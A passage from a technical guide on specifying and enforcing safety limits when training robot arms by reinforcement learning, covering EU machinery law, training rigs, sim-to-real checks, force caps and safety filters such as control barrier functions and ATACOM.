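Machine builders had to state such limits long before robots learned by trial and error. ISO 12100, the general international standard on machine risk assessment, requires designers to start by setting a machine's limits, including its uses, the space it moves through and how long its parts last. They must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, was last revised in 2025 and has two parts, one for the robot itself and one for complete robot applications. In the plug example, the application includes the gripper, the cable and the fence, so approving the arm alone wouldn't establish that the skill is safe.

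Similar duties are law in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to determine a machine's limits as part of their risk assessment. It defines intended use as use that follows the instructions, and reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the instructions don't intend but that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". Reaching in to free a jammed plug is an example of such misuse, so writing "keep hands clear" in the manual isn't enough.

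The regulation also has rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. Their control systems must not cause them to act beyond their "defined task and movement space". It must be possible to correct such a machine at all times. More generally, neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, explicitly including during the learning phase.

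A controller can keep the gripper inside a box that marks its movement space, but it's harder to tell whether the robot is still performing its task. If the gripper picks up a screwdriver inside the box and pushes it into the socket, the robot is no longer performing its task, even though the gripper never left the box. The developer therefore needs to define the permitted objects and actions as well as the boundaries.

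It's unclear which policies the rules on self-evolving behaviour cover, because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A policy that keeps learning in the factory seems to qualify. A policy that the manufacturer trains and then freezes before sale is more debatable, since its behaviour no longer changes, but the duties on limits, intended use and foreseeable misuse still apply to it. Freezing a policy also makes it much easier to argue that it is safe. Adelard notes that for a system that keeps learning, the developer would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which is likely to be infeasible in most cases.

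A customer who retrains the policy for a new cable could also face legal duties, because the regulation treats some later changes, including software changes, as substantial modifications. A change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so that the machine needs certain additional protection. A manufacturer that expects customers to retrain a skill should plan for retraining and state the permitted limits.

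The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes machinery built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories, so an experimental plug rig could be exempt while the commercial version is not. It also excludes machinery specially designed for nuclear installations if complying with the regulation could undermine nuclear safety.

In July 2026, the European Union changed its rules so that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will reach machinery mainly through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add corresponding health and safety requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. A Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms that the January 2027 date hasn't changed. The amendment to the machinery rules also applies in Northern Ireland.

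British nuclear law mostly sets out what operators must achieve, not how. The regulatory sandbox described earlier found no fundamental conflict between this approach and two proposed AI uses. But ONR added that whether either use could meet its safety requirements would depend on the detailed design, the amount of assurance and the context of use. These findings aren't a formal regulatory position.

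The sandbox discussions centred on three claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them initially, and it continues to meet them. The third claim can fail if conditions in use drift from those tested. ONR recommends monitoring for such shifts and deciding in advance which changes require new tests. For the plug, a replacement camera of the same model might need only the marker check, while a new cable would need new insertion and force tests.

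### When the list of conditions never ends

A plug skill has few enough conditions to list. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (September 2026) argue that listing conditions doesn't work for a robot that can cook, clean and repair things in any home. They distinguish physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and limiting force, from semantic safety, which depends on what objects and situations mean. For example, a robot shouldn't give a baby a whole blueberry or cover a space heater with a blanket, and it may turn off a building's electricity only during scheduled maintenance.

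Such rules are hard to express as limits on positions and forces. A blanket's position is the same whether the object beneath it is a heater or a stool, and the danger may appear only hours later. Sinha and colleagues conclude that listing every semantic constraint is infeasible, and the number of possible combinations supports them. A set of 200 household objects contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three, and the right action can also depend on who is in the room.

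General rules would shorten the list. "Put nothing flammable on a hot surface" covers the blanket and thousands of other cases. But this rule would be harder to apply, because the robot would have to recognise what is flammable and what is hot.

The set of trained conditions is also hard to define for the many general-purpose robots that use models trained on huge amounts of text and images from the internet. Sinha and colleagues ask what it would mean for a situation to fall outside such a model's training data. A developer can say whether the plug policy was trained with a stiff cable, but may be unable to find out whether a general-purpose model's training data included anything like a particular kitchen.

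### Inferring limits while the robot moves

If nobody can list the constraints in advance, the robot could work them out as it operates. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder et al., 2026) presents CORE, a system that does this for mobile robots. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, generates simple rules from the camera view using four relations: on, near, around and between. For example, the rules can mark the area around a wet-floor sign as unsafe and close off the space between traffic cones in a line.

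A second model finds those objects in the image. CORE then uses depth measurements to mark safe and unsafe areas on a floor map divided into 20 cm squares. A safety filter checks each proposed movement against the map and changes the movement only as much as needed to keep the robot out of the unsafe areas.

The researchers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half of the 60 runs, the robot's ordinary controller tried to drive somewhere unsafe. In the other half, the planned route was safe and the filter was supposed to let the robot through. They compared CORE with three alternatives:

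| Source of the safety rules | Safe runs completed | Unsafe runs prevented |
|---|---|---|
| CORE, from camera images | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Correct rules for the site, given in advance | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| General rules, written by a language model without seeing the site | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

CORE did far better than general rules written without knowledge of the site, but no better than correct rules given in advance. The experiment therefore supports run-time inference in unfamiliar places, but gives no reason to abandon advance rules where the developer knows the site, as with a plug and socket on a fixed bench.

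On a real four-legged robot, CORE completed 13 of 15 safe runs and prevented 13 of 15 unsafe ones. With so few runs, the true rate of prevention could be anywhere from about 62% to 96%. Most failures came from putting a constraint in the wrong place or misidentifying an object. The mathematical guarantee covers only 90% of journeys, and it assumes that the researchers measured the model's detection rate correctly and that the robot recognises an unsafe area before entering it.

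That last assumption depends on how quickly the vision-language model recognises danger. In two of the 60 simulated runs, it did so too late. On 100 test images, it averaged 4.1 seconds per image and identified unsafe areas correctly 85% of the time. The model, Gemma 3 27B, dates from 2025, and newer ones should be faster and more accurate. But a hand moving at 2 metres per second crosses the 15 cm between the plug and its socket in less than a tenth of a second, so a gate switch is likely to remain the better choice for that hazard.

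### Why some of the specification should still come first

Run-time inference still requires people to specify some things in advance. CORE's developers chose the four relations, the general safety instructions, the size of the map squares and the probability at which a square counts as safe. They also decided which test runs were unsafe. Without those decisions, they couldn't have calculated a success rate or judged whether a newer version was better.

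Hazard analysis also depends on a specification of expected behaviour. Adelard reports that current AI applications generally lack one, and that this is part of the reason hazard analysis is very difficult. If a developer can't say what a robot is supposed to do in a kitchen, an analyst has little basis for asking what happens when it does something else.

Sinha and colleagues say existing methods give strong assurances of physical safety, and they want developers to build in safety from the beginning. They don't propose discarding fixed limits. Their argument is strongest against the idea that a fixed list could be complete, and much weaker against limits that should hold everywhere, such as a maximum force near people. It also applies less to a general-purpose robot bought to do one job in one place.

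The two approaches can work together if the robot may act only where both allow it:

permitted actions = actions within the fixed limits ∩ actions within the inferred limits.

The inferred rules can then make the robot more cautious but can't allow anything the fixed limits forbid. If the vision-language model overlooks a hand near the plug, the gate switch still stops the arm, and if the model mistakes a shadow for a hand, the robot skips one insertion.

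An extra restriction can still cause harm if it takes effect at the wrong moment. A false alarm could stop the arm with the plug half in, or make a household robot put down a hot pan on the nearest surface. The developer therefore has to decide in advance what the robot does when the inferred rules permit no way to continue, and test that response from the middle of the task as well as the start.

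## Building a training environment that can measure, reset and contain

The plug's specification refers to half-millimetre gaps, forces along two axes, a closed gate and episodes that start with a jammed plug. A robot arm on a bare bench can't measure most of these or set up the next attempt, so developers build an instrumented training environment, a physical or simulated setup with the sensing, resets and barriers that training needs.

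### Five jobs

| Job | Usual equipment | What it serves in the plug's specification |
|---|---|---|
| Measure state and success | Cameras, joint encoders, a force sensor, a test circuit through the socket | The success condition and the force limits |
| Reset the scene | A script that pulls the plug out and returns the arm to its start, or a person | The start states |
| Contain damage | Limits on movement, a compliant controller, a fence, cheap spare sockets | The force limits during training, and keeping people out of reach |
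| Stop the robot | An emergency stop button, a gate switch, a timer that cuts in when sensor readings stop arriving | The ending conditions and the stopping time |
| Log what happened | Time-stamped readings, commands, resets and takeovers | The evidence for every requirement |

A sensor has to take readings often enough to check the requirement it is used for. If a hard press lasts 20 milliseconds and the rig reads the force once per step, at ten steps a second, it will miss about four in five such presses. Reading the force several hundred times a second and keeping the highest value for each step avoids this.

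The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) warns that if a reset fails unnoticed, the next attempt starts from an unintended state and enters the training data under the wrong label. For example, if the reset script leaves the plug in its socket, the next episode begins with the circuit closed and the learner gets a reward for doing nothing. Checking that the circuit is open before each episode would catch this.

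Containment can also change what the robot learns. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes eight robot stations where leaving the safe region counts as a failure and triggers a reset. With a yes/no reward, this discourages the policy from leaving, because leaving ends its chance to succeed. With a reward of −100·d per step, where d is the distance to the goal in metres, it can encourage leaving, because the reset stops the penalties. The main term in Schoettler and colleagues' connector reward has this form. A policy that takes 50 steps to bring the plug in steadily from 15 cm loses about 375 points before discounting, while one that leaves the region after five steps loses about 75. To prevent this, the developer would have to add a large penalty for leaving or a large bonus for success.

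The log should record what the safeguards do as well as what the robot does. The two-armed rig in *ProgressFlip* (2026) records the control mode and the time of each human takeover alongside its camera and joint data. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends also recording human resets and any interventions that stop an action from reaching the robot. Without a record of blocked commands, a developer can't tell whether a policy is gentle or a safety filter is blocking its rough actions.

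### Two physical setups

The AID team's rig at York uses a UR16e industrial arm with a two-finger gripper. Depth cameras on either side cover as much of the mock glovebox as possible. Imrie and Stefanakos explain that the team added 3D-printed "fuel pellets" for the arm to handle and a makeshift transparent wall, which can cause visual problems for the cameras. The team also built a replica of the rig in Gazebo, a robotics simulator, for training.

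This rig keeps some of the visual difficulty of a real glovebox without the radioactivity, so a dropped pellet does no harm. The rig can measure how often the arm hits the wall. But because its wall is makeshift, the requirement to preserve the glovebox's integrity needs separate evidence of how hard a blow would crack a real wall.

In *RoHIL*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a typical tabletop system for learning on the real robot. It has a Franka arm with a wrist camera, and the operator can take over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the arm in three dimensions. To learn USB insertion, the robot started from 20 demonstrations and trained for 30,000 steps, which would take 50 minutes at ten steps per second. Each attempt lasted up to 150 steps, and then a script reset the scene.

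Other tasks on the same rig, flipping a circuit breaker and wiping a table, needed a person to reset them. Insertion is easier to automate because the socket doesn't move. *USER* (2026), which describes software for training real robots, notes that a fixed slot simplifies both resets and success checks. For tasks that are harder to automate, its operators reset the scene themselves and report success with a foot pedal.

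### When is a simulator accurate enough?

A simulator makes all five jobs easy. The program already holds every position and force, it can restore any starting state, and no hardware gets damaged. The hard part is showing that the results apply to a real robot.

*Learnings from deploying Human in the Loop Reinforcement Learning (HIL-SERL) on SO-101*, by Kim, Saha and colleagues, describes a hobby project in which a policy trained in simulation failed on the real arm. After 16 hours of training, the policy could comfortably pick up simulated cubes. The team suspected that differences in colours, shadows, camera mounting and calibration caused the failure, but didn't isolate the cause. Training from scratch on the real arm, with tight limits on the arm's movement, later produced a working policy in about 40 minutes.

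*Training a Reach Policy for Real Robot Deployment*, a tutorial for the widely used simulator Isaac Lab, requires the real robot to provide the same observations as the simulated one, respond to commands similarly, and process the policy's outputs identically. For instance, the tutorial's policy commands 60 small joint movements a second, so a real controller that sent only 30 commands a second would move the arm at half the speed.

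The tutorial also varies the simulated joints' stiffness between 90% and 110% of its nominal value, and their damping between 75% and 150%. These ranges help only if they include the real robot's stiffness and damping, which the developer can measure.

For York's simulator, Imrie and Stefanakos say the evidence will include the accuracy of the physics engine and how closely the simulated setup matches the physical one. They don't give a pass mark, and a single one wouldn't make sense, because a simulator can be accurate enough for one requirement and not for another. Suppose a real plug and arm together behave like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, but the simulator uses 1,500. A policy that pushes 5 mm past first contact produces 10 newtons in reality and 7.5 in simulation. The success rates may still match, even though the simulated force is a quarter too low.

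A developer can test the simulator against the force requirement as follows:

1. Send the same commands to the real and simulated arms from 59 randomly chosen starting positions.
2. For each pair, subtract the simulated peak force from the real one.
3. Take the largest difference. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of future differences will be no larger, because the chance that all 59 fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.
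4. Lower the force limit in simulation by that amount.

If the largest difference is 2 newtons, the simulated limit becomes 8 newtons, which is still enough to seat a plug that needs 7. If the difference is 4 newtons, the limit becomes 6, and the simulator is not accurate enough for this requirement, however well it predicts success. The developer should repeat the comparison with the trained policy, since training can lead the policy into situations where the simulator's errors earn reward. If the limit must hold in every attempt, 95% coverage is not enough, and the real arm still needs its own force limit.

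Recent measurements show that the gap between simulation and reality can be large. Xiao and colleagues built real and simulated versions of a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. Three AI coding agents tried to develop a control program for each version. All three succeeded in simulation, but only one succeeded on the real robot, where friction and the block's movements varied from trial to trial. This measure is coarse because it covers only three agents. It also compares how hard it is to develop a program in each setting, not how well a finished policy transfers. Wang and colleagues' tests of assembly policies in simulation and on a real arm are better evidence on transfer.

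The gap can also affect how well a robot performs a task it can already do. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a small humanoid in simulation to walk, then roughly doubled its real walking speed with 20 minutes of training on hardware. Some of that gain may have come simply from the extra practice.

### Training beside simulated people

Simulation is especially useful when a robot could hit a person, because random exploration next to a real person would be unacceptable. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) presents a benchmark of eight tasks in which a robot works near or with a simulated person, including handovers, lifting a board together and hammering. The person's movements come from motion-capture recordings of people doing those tasks.

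The benchmark includes a safety shield, called SaRA shield, that checks the robot's movements while the policy trains. One action can last 200 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 40 cm, so checking once per action would force the robot to be very cautious. The shield instead checks 25 times per action, or about every 8 milliseconds:

1. It plans the next small step of the intended movement, followed by an emergency manoeuvre that brings the robot to a safe stop.
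2. It calculates everywhere the robot and the person could be during that time.
3. If the plan is safe, the robot takes the small step. Otherwise, it follows the last emergency manoeuvre that passed the check.

By default, the robot stops before a possible collision. That would make handovers impossible, so a second mode allows contact but first slows the robot to 5 mm per second.

Thumm and colleagues trained policies on six of the tasks. The policies largely solved reaching and picking up objects, and partly solved lifting together and handing an object to a person. They did not solve taking an object from a person or stacking together with the methods the team tried. On the pick-and-place task, rewarding the policy for acting like a scripted expert raised its success rate to close to 100%, above the expert's own. The benchmark shows that a robot can be safe without being useful, since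 the shield protects the person even when the policy can't do the task.

For the lifting task, the researchers trained policies on seven of nine recorded movements and tested them on the other two. Performance dropped only slightly, which suggests that the policies can handle new recordings of the same activity. However, the recorded people respond to the robot only at a few set points, such as when a handover finishes, and they don't flinch or try to help when the robot hesitates.

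The shield's guarantee also depends on the simulator, which supplies the position and speed of each body part. Cameras around a real bench would be slower and less accurate. If they misplaced a hand by 5 cm and reported it 50 milliseconds late, a hand moving at 2 metres per second could be up to 15 cm from its reported position. The shield would have to allow for that error, which would make the robot stop more often. The benchmark can add noise and delay to its measurements, so a developer can measure the loss in performance before buying the cameras. Thumm and colleagues report that they had already used a policy trained in this environment successfully with real people.

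### When the instruments are gone

Many of these instruments are available only during training. A policy that relies on one can perform well in training and then fail without it, and ordinary training results won't show that reliance.

It is usually safe to give extra sensor readings only to the network that estimates future reward, because the finished robot doesn't use that network. But this can cause problems if training continues somewhere those readings are missing. Hu and colleagues had to train this network from scratch on the real humanoid because some of the simulator's readings weren't available there. A policy trained with the extra readings may stop working without them.

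The policy never receives the signal from the plug's test circuit, but that signal ends each training episode once the plug is fully in. The robot therefore never practises what to do next, and if the factory's sockets have no test circuit, it may keep pushing.

To test for both problems, the developer can disconnect all training-only sensors from the robot while still recording their readings, and let each attempt run for the full 300 steps. If the success rate drops, the policy needed one of the sensors. If the force rises after insertion, ending each episode early was hiding a hazard.

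**Fixtures.** Clamps, fixed lamps and a standard starting pose speed up training by removing variation that the robot will meet later. Policies trained with HIL-SERL usually reach near-perfect success in their original setting. When Zhang and colleagues changed the lighting by 60% on their own scale, their HIL-SERL policy for the USB task succeeded in only half of 60 attempts, mainly because of glare on the gripper's jaws.

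They then used an AI model to recreate the recorded images under four other kinds of lighting, keeping the original actions and rewards, and retrained the policy without moving the robot. The retrained policy succeeded in all 60 attempts under the changed lighting, which is enough to support a success rate of 95% in those conditions. The circuit-breaker policy reached only 83%. Relighting images also can't help with a change in friction or a loose clamp.

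To test the fixtures, the developer changes them one at a time within the stated operating context, then several together. For the plug, that means moving the lamps, shifting the socket and using a different clamp. If a small change causes many failures, the developer needs to train with more variation or add the fixture to the operating context.

A policy can also learn to use a barrier as a guide. If the plug always slides along the edge of the permitted area and stops beside the socket, the policy may never learn to stop there by itself. Liu and colleagues checked for this by switching off all automatic interventions during their final 50 test episodes, so the successes came from the policy alone.

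Switching off a force limit is riskier, so the developer can do it in simulation or with a spare socket, or leave the limit on and count how often it changes a command. Even with the limit in place, a policy that relies on it is less safe than the earlier estimate for a policy with a separate guard, which assumed that the policy rarely needs the guard. If the policy learns to push until the limit stops it, and does so in one attempt in ten, a limit that misses one error in 100 lets through a dangerous push in one attempt in 1,000.

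Hu and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by removing support gradually. A robot arm held their humanoid up by elastic ropes and moved down 2 cm over 50,000 steps, until the ropes carried almost none of the humanoid's weight. The ropes stayed attached during the tests, so they don't quite show unaided walking. A stricter test would leave the ropes slack and use the arm's force sensor to confirm that they carry no load unless the robot falls.

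The plug's training setup can now be specified too (the figures are illustrations):

- Before each episode: the circuit is open, the arm is within 2 mm of its intended starting position, and the sideways force is below 0.5 newtons.
- During each episode: the rig reads the force 500 times a second and logs every command before and after the safety limits act on it.
- Final test: training-only sensors and automatic corrections are off, the lamps and socket position vary across the operating context, and the safety limits stay on but change a command in at most one attempt in 100.

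### Learning without instruments

In *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning*, Gupta, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argued for leaving the instruments out from the start, because a home has no reset mechanism, no motion-capture system and nobody to supply rewards. A robot that needs them can't keep learning where people use it. They also objected to simulation, because it never matches reality exactly and building a new one for every task and place can be too expensive.

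Gupta and colleagues replaced each instrument with something the robot could learn. A second policy replaced resets by moving the objects into unfamiliar arrangements between attempts. One network compressed camera images into a few useful features, and another learned to recognise success from example images. A three-fingered hand learned to turn a valve and sort beads overnight with nobody involved. Gupta and colleagues acknowledged that the tasks were fairly simple and the workspace small, and they left safe long-term operation to future work.

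Researchers later found other ways to avoid manual resets. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes several, including learning to undo a task and choosing tasks that reset each other. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) report in *Practice Is Not Free* that one team used the second approach to train a robot hand for over 60 hours without human resets. Telrandhe and Sharma's own low-cost arm alternates between putting a cube in a tray and taking it out.

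Telrandhe and Sharma used fixed policies trained from demonstrations, so their results measure how well the resets work rather than how well a robot learns. In the first ten-minute session, the arm succeeded in 6 of 11 attempts and needed human help once. Failures took up 56% of the policies' running time. In later sessions with the same simple scheduling rule, 79% of attempts succeeded and failures took up 27% of running time.

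Starting positions mattered a great deal. The policy for filling the tray succeeded in 10 of 10 trials when a person placed the cube, but in only 28 of 47 when the robot had to continue from its own previous attempts. An earlier version of the loop failed all five times because the arm started each attempt wherever the last one had ended, while every demonstration had started from the same pose. Returning the arm to that pose fixed the problem. *CRONOS* (2026) similarly found that when training large, pre-trained robot policies, resetting the scene less often made learning less efficient, but resetting just the arm, which needs no person, helped substantially.

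The most successful recent systems save human labour by adding instruments. Hu and colleagues' supporting arm catches the humanoid when it falls and lifts it back up, while a treadmill's speed provides the reward. In a separate experiment, the humanoid learned to swing from ropes in 15 minutes, without any training in simulation. Xiao and colleagues had AI agents write the success checks and reset programs for their stations, with some human feedback at the start. The agents took more than an hour and a half to develop a nearly perfect policy for inserting pins with one robot, and about 40 minutes with eight.

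Xiao and colleagues' stations can reset the robot to just before the hardest part of a task, which is good for practice but leaves the robot's approach to that part untested. Their headline success rate of 99% allows up to eight tries per attempt. If the tries were independent, a 44% success rate per try would be enough to reach 99%. The plug's requirement therefore needs to specify how many times, if any, the robot may pull back and try again.

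Learning without instruments is easiest to justify for robots that must adapt to homes. When a robot is learning to insert a plug in a factory, the developer needs most of the measuring equipment anyway to test the finished skill, so leaving it out of training saves little. Paired tasks are still useful, because a robot that learns to unplug can undo each insertion and try again. But unplugging has its own hazards, such as bending the pins by pulling at an angle, so it needs its own requirements before the robot starts to practise it.

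## Limiting what the robot can sense and do

Without limits, a policy for inserting a plug could send the gripper anywhere the arm can reach, and almost none of those places is near the socket. Before training, developers therefore choose what the policy observes, which movements it can command, how far each command can move the gripper and how hard the arm can push. These choices give the robot less to learn and fewer ways to cause damage.

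Some developers also treat the limits as proof of safety. According to Hugging Face's *HIL-SERL Real Robot Training Workflow Guide*, written for people who train low-cost arms, bounding the robot's actions "guarantees safety". Whether the limits make the robot safe depends on how they work and what they don't cover.

### Choosing observations and commands

Camera images make up most of an insertion policy's input. Two colour images of 128 by 128 pixels, the size Hugging Face's guide recommends, contain about 98,000 numbers, while the arm's own readings add a few dozen at most. The guide also advises cropping each image to the work area, because shadows and people in the background can interfere with learning.

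The crop also determines the finest detail available to the policy. If a 128-pixel image spans 10 cm of the bench, each pixel covers 0.8 mm, which is too coarse to show the 0.5 mm gap that distinguishes an unseated plug from a seated one. If the developer crops the image to 4 cm before shrinking it, each pixel covers 0.3 mm. But a tight crop also removes an approaching hand from view, so a policy that receives only cropped images can't be relied on to avoid it.

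SERL and HIL-SERL both express the gripper's position relative to where it started the episode, and each command relative to where the gripper is now. A new starting position then looks the same to the policy as a socket that has moved, so the policy can succeed even if someone moves the socket partway through. But the policy no longer receives the gripper's absolute position on the bench, so it can't learn to avoid a fixed obstacle that the cameras don't show. Something outside the policy has to keep the robot away from such obstacles.

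The designer must also choose what the policy commands. A Franka arm has seven joints, and a policy that commanded each one would have to learn how their movements combine. Most insertion systems instead command the hand, using three numbers for how far it moves and three for how it rotates, and a controller works out the joint movements. Pushing the plug straight in then takes one number instead of seven coordinated ones. Commanding the hand also makes it easy to write limits on its position.

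### A published set of limits

In their plug experiments, Liu and colleagues let the gripper move 3 cm either way in each horizontal direction, and 16 cm one way and 1 cm the other way along the third axis. This is a box of 6 by 6 by 17 cm, or 612 cubic centimetres. The gripper could turn by up to 0.01 radians (0.6 degrees) either way about each axis. The full-size commands described at the start were 1 cm of movement and 0.06 radians of rotation.

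One way to find such limits is to have a person move the arm through the task while a script records the extreme positions. This process can introduce errors. In Hugging Face's example, the lowest recorded height is 3.36 cm, but the configuration rounds this to 3 cm, which lets the arm go 3.6 mm lower than the person did. The sample output also gives the joints a maximum of −20 and a minimum of 50, so copying those values would set limits that no position satisfies.

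The plug's published limits are also odd, because a full-size turn of 0.06 radians is six times the permitted 0.01. If early commands are spread evenly over the scale, only one in six stays within the limit about any one axis, and fewer than one in 200 stay within it about all three. The software has to alter or reject the rest.

The box also extends about 1 cm past the seated position, because it allows 16 cm of travel and the gripper starts about 15 cm away. If the plug jams, commanding the gripper to move into that extra centimeter produces the 20-newton push described in the hazard analysis, even though the commanded position stays inside the box.

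The plug's requirement allows starting positions up to 3 cm off-centre. If the box is fixed, some episodes begin at its wall. If the box moves with the starting position, the socket can end up at the wall. A box extending 4 cm on each side of the centre would leave a margin.

### What the box leaves out

A workspace box usually limits only a single point on the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things. On a seven-joint arm, the elbow can swing while the hand stays still, as a person's can with a palm flat on a table. A policy that commands only the hand doesn't control this movement, so the controller needs its own limits on the elbow.

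The held object can also stick out of the box. If the plug extends 4 cm beyond the gripper's reference point, its pins can be 4 cm outside the box while the software reports that the gripper is inside. The cable can reach further, and if the plug slips in the gripper, a calculation based on its usual position will be wrong.

The arm also needs room to stop. At speed v, with a reaction delay t and braking at a, it travels

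d = v·t + v²/(2a).

With a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², an arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels about 4 cm before it stops, 2.5 cm during the delay and 1.6 cm while braking. At that speed, an arm crossing the centre of the published box would leave the box even if the stop command came at the centre. The plug policy takes ten 1 cm steps a second at most, which limits it to 10 cm/s along each axis, and it stops in about 1.3 cm. A software wall that triggers the stop should therefore be at least 1.3 cm inside the real one.

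### Capping the force

Position limits say little about force, because a plug can jam anywhere near the socket. SERL handles force through an impedance controller, which makes the gripper behave as if a spring and a shock absorber connected it to a target. Luo and colleagues give the force as

F = k_p·e + k_d·ė + F_ff + F_cor.

Here e is the target's position minus the gripper's, ė is how fast that difference changes, k_p is the stiffness and k_d the damping. F_ff is any force that the developer adds directly, and F_cor corrects for effects of the arm's own motion. (The paper defines e the other way round, which would push the gripper away from its target unless the gains were negative.)

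The policy sets a new target ten times a second, and the controller recalculates the force 1,000 times a second. When the plug jams, the target keeps moving and the force builds up, as in the hazard analysis. Reference limiting prevents this by holding the target within a distance Δ of the gripper:

|e| ≤ Δ, so the spring force is at most k_p·Δ.

If the stiffness is 2,000 newtons per metre and Δ is 4 mm, the spring pushes with at most 8 newtons, no matter how far into the socket the policy commands the robot to move.

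A developer could instead shrink the policy's steps, but that would slow every movement, including those through empty air. A delicate circuit board might need a Δ of 0.1 mm, and crossing 15 cm in steps that small would take 1,500 steps, five times the plug's limit. Reference limiting avoids this because the controller moves the target up to 100 times during each policy step. In free space, the gripper follows the target, so the target can keep advancing. Luo and colleagues confirmed this on a Franka arm, where the controller held the target back when the arm was against a table but allowed fast movement through the air.

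The cap on the spring isn't a cap on the total force, however. In one control cycle, e can swing from −Δ to +Δ at most, so with a control frequency f the bound on the spring and damping terms together is

k_p·Δ + 2·k_d·Δ·f.

If the damping is 90 newton-seconds per metre, this comes to 8 + 720 = 728 newtons. To reach that worst case, the target would have to jump from one side of the gripper to the other in a millisecond. If the target advances on a jammed plug at 5 mm per second, damping adds only about 0.5 newtons. The developer therefore has to limit the target's speed as well as its distance from the gripper before claiming a 10-newton limit.

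The formula also leaves out F_ff. For fast tasks such as flipping an object in a pan, HIL-SERL commands forces directly, and capping e doesn't limit those forces.

The cap also doesn't cover the moment of impact. When a mass m moving at speed v hits a surface of stiffness K, the peak force is roughly v·√(K·m). If m is 3 kg and K is 100,000 newtons per metre, an arm arriving at 10 cm per second hits with about 55 newtons, and one arriving at 5 mm per second hits with about 3. The arm therefore has to slow down before contact, but as currently written, the plug's requirement slows it only while the plug touches the socket.

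Many industrial arms can't use this method as it stands because they control position and lack compliant force control. *Bayesian optimization with unknown constraints in graphical skill models* (2022) describes a workaround for inserting a screwdriver into a screw head. A controller regulates force along some axes and speed along others, and the task is divided into a fixed sequence of simple movements, so the robot has to learn only the settings of each movement. This restricts the skill far more than a box does, and it works only if the expert has chosen the right sequence.

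### Four ways to enforce a limit

Once a developer has chosen a limit, there are four common ways to enforce it:

| Method | What happens at the limit | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Clip the action | Software cuts the command back to the nearest permitted value | The limit and the gripper's position |
| End the episode | The robot stops and resets | The same, plus a safe way to stop and reset |
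| Filter the action | A separate component replaces an action that would lead to a breach | How the robot moves, where obstacles are, and which states still allow a safe way out |
| Make every action safe | Software converts whatever the policy chooses into a permitted movement | How the robot moves, a smooth formula for each limit, and how fast obstacles move |

Clipping takes little computation and works well for enforcing workspace boxes and step-size limits. However, it ignores momentum, and a target inside the box can still lie on the far side of an obstacle.

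Ending the episode when the robot crosses a limit teaches the policy to stay away from that limit if ending early earns less reward than continuing. The distance penalty in an earlier example did not meet this condition. Because the episode ends only after the robot has crossed the limit, this method suits limits that can be crossed without damage. In a factory, there is no next episode, so the developer has to decide what the robot does after it stops.

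Filters look ahead. A shield works from a simplified model with a finite number of states and blocks actions that could lead to an unsafe one. A control barrier function works with continuous movement. It is a function h that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter permits a command u in state s only if

ḣ(s, u) ≥ −α(h(s)),

where ḣ is how fast h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If a proposed command fails this test, the filter usually picks the closest command that passes.

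For the plug, h can be the distance to the wall of the box, with α(h) = 2h. The arm may then approach the wall at up to 6 cm per second from 3 cm away, 2 cm per second from 1 cm away, and not at all once it reaches the wall. This does not limit sideways movement.

This version assumes that the arm responds to commands instantly. With α(h) = 10h, an arm 3 cm from the wall may move toward it at 30 cm per second. If its position readings are 0.1 seconds old, the arm reaches the wall before the filter detects any movement. The gentler setting leaves enough time to slow down.

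In the benchmarks of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), substituting a safe action for an unsafe one did better than moving the unsafe action to the nearest safe value or hiding unsafe actions from the policy. Moving an action only to the edge of the safe set leaves the robot at that edge, and the survey suggests aiming some distance inside it. The survey also lists the need for expert knowledge of formal verification as a practical obstacle to using these methods.

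### Making every action safe with ATACOM

ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) converts the policy's actions before they reach the arm. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), co-written by two of ATACOM's developers, explains the idea with a sphere. A point that always moves along the surface of a sphere never leaves it. Similarly, ATACOM turns the safety limits into a surface and lets the policy choose only directions along it.

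Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, set out the mathematics. They write each limit as k(s) ≤ 0, where k could be minus the distance to a wall. They then add a slack variable μ, which measures the room left, so that

k(s) + μ = 0.

All safe states, each paired with its slack, form the surface. An arm that moves towards the wall must use up slack at the same rate. The method makes slack harder to use as it runs out, through the rule

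μ̇ = α(μ)·u_μ, with α(μ) = e^(βμ) − 1,

where u_μ is a virtual command and β sets how close to the wall the slowing begins. For an arm moving along one axis, the actual speed is the chosen speed multiplied by α/√(1 + α²). If β is 1 per centimetre, the arm moves at 99.9% of the chosen speed when it is 3 cm from the wall, 86% at 1 cm, 10% at 1 mm, and zero at the wall.

With many joints and limits, the full command is

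[u_s, u_μ] = −J⁺ψ − λJ⁺c + B·u.

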